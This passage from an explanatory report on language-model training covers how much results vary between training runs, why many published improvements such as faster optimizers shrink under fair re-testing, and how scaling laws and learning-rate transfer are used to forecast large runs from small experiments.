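Larger swings happen when many answers depend on the same tendency. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on logic problems with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown". In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of problem hardly changed, and the researchers judge that its ability hadn't changed either.

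When a team tests its model also adds noise. For each of 12 combinations of model size and data, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the effect of the warm-up at the final checkpoint with its average over six checkpoints. On the grammar test, the effect changed sign in six of the 12 combinations. In one, an apparent gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 points when averaged. The effect on the average score across ten general tests never changed sign.

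So developers can detect smaller improvements if they compare losses, but a lower loss isn't always what they want. Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary model on 50% more text than the one with web addresses. The ordinary model's loss was about 0.03 lower, a gap nearly four times the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues measured on their much smaller model. Yet both models scored 56.7 on the ten tests. Test scores are closer to what users care about, so a careful team has to accept their noise or spend more compute to average it out.

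### Fine-tuning can vary much more

Fine-tuning often uses little data, and work on BERT showed how much results can then vary by chance. Dodge and colleagues ran 2,100 fine-tuning trials on four tasks, changing only the random seeds. Only 0.0006% of the model's parameters started from random values. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, earlier papers had reported scores of about 70% for the same model, but the best of the 625 trials scored 77.3%. In other trials, training failed and the model did about as well as if it had always given the most common answer.

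Results seem to vary much less between runs when there is more training data. On that task, with 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation was 6.9 points. On a task with 67,000 examples, judging whether film reviews are positive, it was 0.28 points, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Dodge and colleagues also found that poor trials often stood out early, so stopping them and starting new ones gave better results for the same budget.

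Repeated runs still give different results with newer and much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent several weeks trying to improve their model's test scores in Greek, and had built five more training datasets to do it. Then they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

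They measured the noise floor, which is how much results vary when a team changes nothing that matters. The error bar that researchers usually quote covers only the chance involved in which questions ended up in the test. For their test of 1,000 questions, that error bar was ±3.4 points, and they put the variation between training runs at roughly twice as much. The comparison is shaky because three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. They estimated it at 4.4 points, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 27.7. They also point out that the results look more like two normal runs and a bad one than like even scatter.

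The bad run failed to give its final answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the lost points probably had little to do with reasoning. Other behaviour was stable, with all three models reasoning in Greek almost every time and the typical length of their reasoning staying between 132 and 152 words. The amount of noise therefore depends on what is measured as well as on the training run. Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance because the model trains on its own attempts.

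### How many runs a comparison needs

A team can reduce the effect of noise by running each of the two recipes several times and comparing the averages. If the results of single runs of each recipe have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

By the usual convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, so they count a gap as real only if it exceeds 1.96 of those standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 above it:

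$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The table applies the formula to three of the spreads above, rounding up.

| What the team measures | Spread between runs, $s$ | Difference to detect, $d$ | Runs of each recipe, $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 300 million parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 0.0082 | 0.02 | 3 |
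| | | 0.01 | 11 |
| | | 0.005 | 43 |
| Average of ten tests, 3 billion parameters (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 4 |
| | | 0.2 points | 25 |
| Greek test after fine-tuning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8 |
| | | 3.2 points | 30 |

These numbers are a little too low for small $n$, because the formula treats $s$ as known, but the team has to estimate it from the same few runs. A more exact calculation gives 4 runs instead of 3 and 12 instead of 11. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a 90% chance of detection, which raises their two figures to about 11 and 40, both more than their budget allowed.

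Errors in $s$ matter more, since $n$ depends on its square. An estimate of 0.0082 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.005 and 0.024. Detecting a difference of 0.01 could therefore take anywhere from 4 to nearly 90 runs of each recipe. The other two sets of five runs gave similar spreads, so the extremes are unlikely, but a team that has repeated its recipe only two or three times can estimate its noise only very roughly.

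Meeting this standard for every decision would take a lot of compute. Each of Hugging Face's tests on its 1-billion-parameter model took about 288 GPU-hours. If those tests were as noisy as the runs Kim and colleagues measured, each recipe would need 11 runs. Testing 100 recipes would then take about 317,000 GPU-hours, more than SmolLM3's main training run.

Refinement can work with much less certainty, however. Suppose one recipe is better than another by 0.01, and a team runs each once. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0082 \approx 0.0116$, so the better recipe comes out ahead about 81% of the time. If the true difference is 0.005, it comes out ahead 67% of the time. A team that always keeps the winner will make many mistakes, but most will be between recipes that are nearly equal. Over many such choices, the model should still improve.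 The 5% convention suits a published claim about a single change, where a misjudgment does more damage than it does in a recipe that only has to work as a whole.

Repeating runs is also useful when a team does it only for important questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were left with one effect they trusted, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of ordering the training. The difference is smaller than the range across their three seeds, but they measured it across 15 separately trained models, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

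### One run at full scale

Nobody has published repeated training runs of a frontier model. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, and other researchers can't examine the checkpoints. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 4,000 times as much computation as one of those runs. Any estimate of how much full-scale runs vary is therefore an extrapolation from far smaller models.

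There are reasons to expect the ordinary spread to stay small or shrink as runs get larger. Large runs use more data and bigger batches, which average out more of the randomness in each step. Larger models can also do more of the test tasks, so fewer of their answers are near-guesses. In Allen-Zhu's experiments at 1.3 billion parameters, for example, every design scored close to random guessing on two-step reasoning questions. Early results with up to 8 billion parameters and at least ten times as much text clearly showed some of the differences between designs.

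Even when most repeated runs give similar results, an occasional run can still go badly wrong. In *PolyPythias*, this happened only at the largest model size. A developer can tolerate a final loss that might have been 0.2% lower, but it would suffer much more if one run in five went badly wrong and nobody noticed until late. The published repeats are too few and too small to estimate how often bad runs occur.

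A partial check would take far less computing than a second full run. A developer could follow Gao and colleagues and finish a run three times from a checkpoint at 90%, which adds about 20% to the computing required. This would miss any random variation from the first 90% of training, but it would give a minimum estimate of the noise at a scale where no estimate currently exists.

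## Do published improvements hold up when others test them?

Developers take many of their ideas from published papers. A typical paper proposes a change and reports that it beats an existing method, called the baseline. If the gain disappears when somebody else tests it, everyone who built on it has wasted time and computing power. When other researchers have re-tested published gains, many have shrunk and some have vanished, often because the original researchers had tuned the baseline badly.

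### How papers report progress that isn't there

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, put some of the blame on peer review, which rewards technical novelty. Real gains often come from less novel changes, such as better hyperparameters or cleaner data. A paper may therefore present several new components at once without ablations, so readers can't tell which of them helped, if any did.

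Lipton and Steinhardt's best example comes from language modelling before the transformer took over. Researchers had published a series of improvements, which they credited to complex new architectures. In 2018, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed that the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, a standard LSTM performed best, though its design had hardly changed since 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise their own papers and acknowledge that the field's standards of reproducibility were far higher than a decade earlier.

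This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may spend months adjusting a new method but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper. Chance can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, runs each once and publishes only the best result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as in the 3-billion-parameter models described earlier, the team will on average report a gain of almost half a point.

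Test conditions can also favour the new method. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, warns about studies that store a model's parameters at low numerical precision, which produced unrealistically large speed-ups over the standard optimizer. It also criticises comparisons of how quickly each optimizer reaches a target loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops quickly. In these comparisons, the new optimizer often starts and finishes this phase earlier than the baseline, which exaggerates its advantage.

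### Recommendation systems and pruning

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, re-tested neural networks that recommend items such as products or articles. They found 18 relevant papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. When code or data was missing, they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days for a reply. They reproduced seven of the papers.

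They compared those seven methods with much simpler ones, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked. They tuned each simple method with an automated search that tried 35 settings. The neural networks kept the settings that their inventors had reported as best on the same data, so they had no obvious disadvantage. Six of the seven often lost to the simple methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, one neural network had the right item in its top five 42% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everybody, a baseline that the network's original paper had not tried, did so 54% of the time.

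In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches. Weak baselines tend to spread because researchers often compare a new neural network only with earlier ones. Each paper can then report a real improvement on the last one even if all the networks perform worse than a method that nobody included in the comparison.

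Research on pruning had a different problem, which was that its results were hard to compare. Pruning removes parameters from a network so that it is smaller and takes less computation to run. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected 81 papers and found results on 49 datasets and 132 architectures. The most common pairing of dataset and architecture appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented techniques from the 1980s.

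As a result, Blalock and colleagues couldn't tell which method was best or how much the field had progressed in three decades. They had no doubt that pruning works, though, because a large share of the papers had confirmed that it can shrink a network a lot with little or no loss of accuracy. A messy literature can show that a type of technique is useful without showing which version of it is best.

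### Faster optimizers, tested again

Better optimizers matter more directly for scaling, because one that needs half as much text to reach the same loss roughly halves the cost of a run. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Many papers have claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues re-tested ten rival optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), the most thorough recent re-test.

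They first showed that the AdamW baseline had been weak. Several papers had used a learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe to train models of about 100 million parameters. Tuning that one number made AdamW about twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than AdamW would therefore have looked about twice as fast if its inventors had tuned its learning rate but not AdamW's.

Wen and colleagues used models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of text ranged from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, to eight times that. They tuned each optimizer in three phases:

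1. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went on until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data.
2. They picked out the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and tuned only those in six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to choose settings for the largest models.

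The formula for a hyperparameter $h$ was

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each optimizer. As a check, the team ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that the search found.

The team defined speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer needed. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 140 billion tokens to reach the loss the new optimizer reaches with 100 billion. No optimizer exceeded 1.4. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speed-up was up to 1.4 on small models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size,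 Muon no longer improved test scores, averaging 67.0 on ten tests against AdamW's 67.2. The team extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

The ranking of the optimizers also changed during training. Their loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell, so comparing them partway through could identify the wrong winner. Muon led when models trained on less text, but SOAP and another matrix method overtook it when they trained on more.

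A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, ranked Muon below two improved versions of Adam. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Their own batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while the other group's most carefully tuned experiments used 100,000 or fewer, and small batches favour optimizers that smooth out noise. Both rankings may be right for the conditions each group tested.

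### A re-test can be unfair too

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that the speed-up shrinks with size only if researchers choose the wrong settings for the larger models. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters and worked out rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the small model's settings for larger models, the advantage quickly disappeared. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW cut its speed-up to below 1.1 at the largest size.

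Small errors in tuning have large effects here because the loss falls so slowly as computing power grows. If the loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is computing power, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

Qiu and colleagues note that estimates of $\alpha$ for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, settings that leave the loss 2% too high can waste about 40% of the computing power, enough to hide the whole advantage of a better optimizer. By the same formula, a 0.2% difference in loss between random seeds equals only about 4% of the computing power. Bad tuning is therefore more likely than random variation to explain most of the disputed speed-ups.

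The two groups used different data and batch sizes, so neither result disproves the other. Wen and colleagues concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that its weight decay mattered too. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, then proposed Hyperball as a remedy for the shrinking gains. In many of a language model's matrices, doubling every number has almost no effect on the output, because a later step rescales the result. If we picture such a matrix as a long arrow, its effect depends almost entirely on its direction. A sideways step of length 1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but an arrow of length 20 by only about 3. The same step therefore turns the arrow less as the parameters grow,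 and weight decay helps mainly by keeping them from growing too much. Hyperball keeps both the arrow and the step at a fixed length.

With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% without it. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4, which makes small-scale tuning more useful. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, despite the first paper's warning against doing so.

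Within weeks, another group (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied why Muon with Hyperball starts more slowly than ordinary Muon and later overtakes it, in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*. They reproduced part of this pattern by adjusting ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step so that it turned the parameters as fast as Hyperball did. They concluded that Hyperball helps mainly by changing the effective size of the steps, not by finding better directions. Hyperball's inventors had said something similar, but the finding means that developers still have to choose the learning-rate schedule carefully.

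Claims of a twofold speed-up have mostly failed against a well-tuned AdamW, but the claim that matrix methods are faster has held up. For language models of about a billion parameters, careful estimates of the speed-up range from 10% to 40%, and the exact figure is still unsettled. Matrix methods also have some support outside language. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP reached substantially lower losses than AdamW in a benchmark of diffusion models trained on physical systems.

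### Shared code and fair comparisons

The argument over Muon moved quickly because the groups published their code, and some also published logs of their runs. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of the whole field to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on common challenges with a public score. Where all three are routine, a researcher can repeat a new result within minutes of hearing about it and start modifying it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility, and thinks a different technique could have taken deep learning's place if it had received the same investment under the same practices.

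Practice falls short of this. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, a paper calling for better software engineering, followed links to GitHub, a code-sharing site, in papers from the main machine learning conferences. They found 1,008 working code repositories linked from ICML papers in 2024, up from 12 in 2014. The 2024 counts for ICLR and NeurIPS were 898 and 1,568. These are counts of links, some of which may lead to other people's software, so they don't show what share of papers came with code.

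Of the 2024 ICML repositories, 95% had a file introducing the project. About half had a licence. Without one, others may legally do little more than view and copy the code on the site. Only 39% listed the other software they needed in one of the two standard files, though some projects list it elsewhere. About a quarter came as an installable package, and few had automated tests. Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge that skipping this work saves time, which helps researchers in a race to publish.

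Donoho's optimism can be reconciled with the failed re-tests. Rerunning a paper's code checks only whether the program gives the reported score on that dataset. A paper can pass that test and still have compared its method with a badly tuned baseline. But shared code makes unfair comparisons much easier to find. Ferrari Dacrema's group could expose weak comparisons only in the seven papers it could rerun, not in the other eleven. Pruning lacked a common challenge, so both fields met only some of Donoho's conditions.

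Common challenges help only if their rules are good. Donoho concedes that a set of random tweaks can win a close competition by luck. For optimizers, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) offers a shared benchmark to end what it calls a "cycle of hype and abandonment." *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that every paper report how much tuning its baseline received. Such reporting would have exposed the problem with the GPT-3 learning rate much sooner.

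Donoho's view that openness explains the speed of progress is harder to accept in full. Donoho predicted in 2023 that progress through sheer computing power would fade, because training costs couldn't grow another hundredfold, and that open research would overtake the closed companies. Spending has kept rising since, and the strongest models still come from companies that share little about how they made them. Those companies do read the open literature and hire people trained in it, so openness may still deserve much of the credit, but it evidently isn't needed at every stage.

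### What unreliable papers cost a developer

A company can test published ideas itself before adopting them. Suppose that ten out of 100 published ideas help, and the company tests each in a small-scale experiment that detects 80% of the useful ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the others. It would adopt eight useful ideas and four or five useless ones. If each test uses a thousandth of the computing power of a full-scale run, all 100 tests together use a tenth of the computing power of one run.

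Suppose instead that the literature is half as reliable, so that only five ideas in 100 help. Finding eight good ones takes 200 tests, or a fifth of a run. The company does twice as much testing and adopts more ideas that don't help, but it still improves its model. Unreliable papers therefore increase the work needed for progress but don't limit how far it can go. They most affect small teams that lack the resources to check what they read. When companies don't share their failed tests, each also has to discover separately that the same idea doesn't work, which multiplies the work across the industry.

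The calculation assumes that the result of a small test holds for a large model. If the first optimizer re-test is right, a company that tested Muon at 130 million parameters would have greatly overestimated its benefit at 1.2 billion.

Moonshot took that risk when it trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a variant of the Muon optimizer. Its own experiments, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, had suggested that Muon was twice as fast as AdamW. Outside groups later measured much smaller gains, but the run succeeded anyway. The company needed to know only that the optimizer would work, not exactly how much it would help. Measuring how much it saved at that scale would require repeating the trillion-parameter run with AdamW instead.

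Outsiders can't check the claims of a company that keeps its recipe secret, but its own engineers may still be able to reproduce its results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted a paper as impossible to reproduce if it relied only on a company's private data, even though the people who wrote it may have been able to rerun everything quickly. A company also has a strong reason to check an idea before using it in a full-scale run, because a failed run wastes its own money. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether companies check carefully enough.

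## Can small experiments predict a large training run?

A developer that can afford only one full-scale run needs to predict roughly how it will turn out. In the best published case, a team forecast a large run's final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less computing power. Such forecasts work for the average loss of a training recipe that trains smoothly. Developers are much worse at predicting particular abilities, rare failures and the results of recipes unlike any they have tried.

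### Fitting a scaling law

The most widely used scaling law for pretraining has the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no model can predict every next word. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

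To fit the law, a team trains many small models on different amounts of text and records $N$, $D$ and $L$ for each. A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. A careful team leaves its largest runs out of the fit and checks the formula against them before relying on it.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, they give

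$$L = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.580.$$

Now make the model and the text both 70 times larger, which gives 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's model Chinchilla. The size term shrinks by a factor of $70^{0.34} \approx 4.24$ and the data term by $70^{0.28} \approx 3.29$, so

$$L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937.$$

The computing power for a run is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of 4,900.

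The formula also helps in deciding how to divide computing power between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much computing power as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, which is worse than Chinchilla's even though Gopher was four times as large. Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model.

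Scaling laws have misled developers too. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted one that favoured adding parameters much faster than training text, and companies then built models that were too large for the text they trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement between OpenAI's law and DeepMind's to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how well models of each size were tuned.

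The choice of formula alone can make a forecast inaccurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests a version of the formula without the floor $E$ on Pythia, a family of open models. When fitted to the smaller models, this version predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. Adding the floor cut the average error on one set of held-out models from 22% to 6%.

Another trap comes from choosing the small runs too neatly. Many teams give every small model the same number of tokens per parameter, $k$, so that $D = kN$. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that the fit then becomes unreliable, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are usually close. If they are equal, the law becomes

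$$L = E + \frac{A + B/k^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}},$$

and the runs reveal only the sum on top, not $A$ and $B$ separately. Take $\alpha = 0.3$ and $k = 20$. The pair $A = 400$, $B = 400$ and the pair $A = 200$, $B = 891$ then give the same loss for every model size. But for a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or $k = 1{,}000$, the two pairs differ by 0.14, which is a huge error.

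Developers often make this kind of jump because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company tests most changes to its architecture at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter but trains its main models at 500 to 1,000. Developers can fix the fitting problem by including small runs at several ratios.

### Forecasts made before the result

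OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made this kind of forecast famous. The company fitted a curve with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results. OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate but didn't publish the curve's coefficients or the size of the error.

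Marin, an open research project, has since published a forecast that outsiders can check. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in its Delphi family and registered a forecast for the largest in advance, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the computing power of that training run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

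Percentage errors make loss forecasts look a little better than they are, because scaling cannot remove all of the loss. By DeepMind's coefficients, 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would remain at any scale. An error of 0.2% would be about 0.004, or 1.6% of the part that scaling can reduce. That would still be an excellent forecast, but one success could involve some luck. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports that Marin's forecasts for all of Delphi's held-out runs missed by 0.018 on average. A plain fit of the three-term formula missed by 0.149, so much of the accuracy came from Marin's careful method.

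Forecasts get less certain the further they extrapolate, though only slowly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by a factor of $300^{0.01} \approx 1.06$ after a 300-fold extrapolation, and by $10{,}000^{0.01} \approx 1.10$ after a 10,000-fold one. This assumes the curve keeps its shape, which it may not if the developer changes the data or the optimizer.

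Marin's next big run was a harder test. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters that uses about 23 billion of them for each token, and Marin forecast its loss from four smaller runs. By 24 September 2026 the run was 14.6% complete, and Marin's forecast was off by an average of 0.058 on the 14 most recent measurements. In August, Li and Liu had made a forecast from the same four runs and the first 3.84% of the large one, and it was off by only 0.022. When they left out the data from the large run, their method was off by 0.079, worse than Marin's. A little data from the large run therefore made their forecast much more accurate, but a developer gets that data only after committing to the run.

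### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A forecast assumes that the large model will have good settings, and the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. The learning rate shows why. A network's width $n$ is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. A single output of a layer is a weighted sum of those values:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j.$$

Because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, every step changes each weight $w_j$ by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however wide the network is. The changes also tend to push $y$ in the same direction, because that is how training corrects an error. They therefore add up:

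$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|},$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of the inputs. Suppose that average is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. With a width of 1,000, one step changes $y$ by about 1. With a width of 4,000, it changes $y$ by about 4, and training may become unstable. To get the same change as before, the developer has to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

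In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues published a set of rules that make this correction throughout the network, which they called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. A developer who uses it with Adam goes through four steps:

1. Set the starting weights of the inner layers in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. These weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly than the sum of the updates does.
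2. Divide the inner layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width grows. Leave the rate alone for the table that turns tokens into numbers, because a token looks up one row there and nothing adds up over $n$.
3. Scale down the final layer's output as the network gets wider, for the same reason as in the second step.
4. Tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and use the same number for the wide one.

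Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computing power as the pretraining run.

The argument also helps explain why *K2-Horizon* found by experiment that the best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the square root of model size. If only the width $n$ grows, the number of parameters $N$ grows as $n^2$, so a rate proportional to $1/n$ is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

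µP's theory is about width, and it doesn't guarantee transfer when other things change. A longer run usually needs a lower learning rate, for instance. Marin multiplies the rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the rate to about a fifth. Depth, batch size and weight decay can also upset the transfer, and a new optimizer may need new rules, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon. Marin avoided one of these problems by using Adam with Hyperball, which removes the need for weight decay in most weight matrices.

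### Searching small models for a trend

A developer can measure how the best settings change as training runs grow, instead of deriving it. The American company Imbue did this before training a model with 70 billion parameters. Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes a program that proposes settings for a small run, then chooses the next settings based on the run's result and how much compute it used. CARBS records the best result so far at each level of compute. Imbue fitted lines through the settings of those best runs to estimate how each setting should change as runs use more compute.

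Imbue first ran over 1,400 small experiments to tune 21 settings, mostly for the mixture of training text. It then used over 400 more runs to tune seven settings for size, learning rates and batch size. The results pointed to deeper and narrower networks than usual, and the final model had 184 layers. As an intermediate check, Imbue trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens before training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion.

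Imbue says a curve fitted to the smaller runs accurately predicted the large model's performance, but it doesn't say how large the error was. The learning rate fell by a factor of 3, from 0.0012 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.0004 in the large one. The square-root rule would give a factor of 3.2.

A broad search can also find patterns that aren't real. In Imbue's small experiments, a filter that removed unusual text seemed very helpful, but tests at a larger scale showed no benefit. Imbue suspects a chance correlation. With 21 settings to tune, at least one was likely to look useful by accident.

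Lourie and colleagues argue that developers who distrust small experiments have usually tuned them too little. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but imprecise. It became accurate only with 256 combinations, which is a practical number to try at the smallest size, where a model trains in under an hour on one chip.

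Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so finding good settings for them takes more trials. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a setting that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

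This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to tune a large model, but 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. At about four characters per token, it comes to nearly 0.3 in the loss, more than the entire reducible part of Chinchilla's loss. Tuning a large model well enough to avoid wasting computing power may still be hard, even if rough tuning is easy. Lourie and colleagues warn that exact forecasts from such small models compound small errors, and recommend using the models mainly to learn which design scales better.

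Records of past experiments can replace some of the search for good settings, including for other teams. Li and Liu put the settings and results of old runs into a table and used TabPFN, a general program for predicting missing entries in tables, to predict the results of new ones. They tested it on 3,737 of Marin's runs, which varied seven optimizer settings. For each combination of width, batch size and amount of text, they hid all the results and had TabPFN use the results from the other combinations to pick the best settings. On average, its picks gave a loss only 0.0038 above the best available, which is less than half the typical difference between random seeds that Kim and colleagues measured.

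### Judging a run by its beginning

Experienced engineers often stop a run early because its loss curve looks bad. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models can make the same judgement. It used 682 real training runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each run, a forecaster received the first 20% of the curve and predicted eight later points. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

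Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with the laziest one possible, which is that the curve will stay where it is. For one run, they computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average error of repeating the last value}}.$$

They took the geometric mean of these ratios over the runs in each group, then over the groups, to get $R$, and defined the skill score as $S = 1 - R$. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. If repeating the last value misses by 0.10 on average and a forecaster misses by 0.034, the forecaster scores 0.66.

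| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by individuals and small groups | 0.31 | 0.07 |

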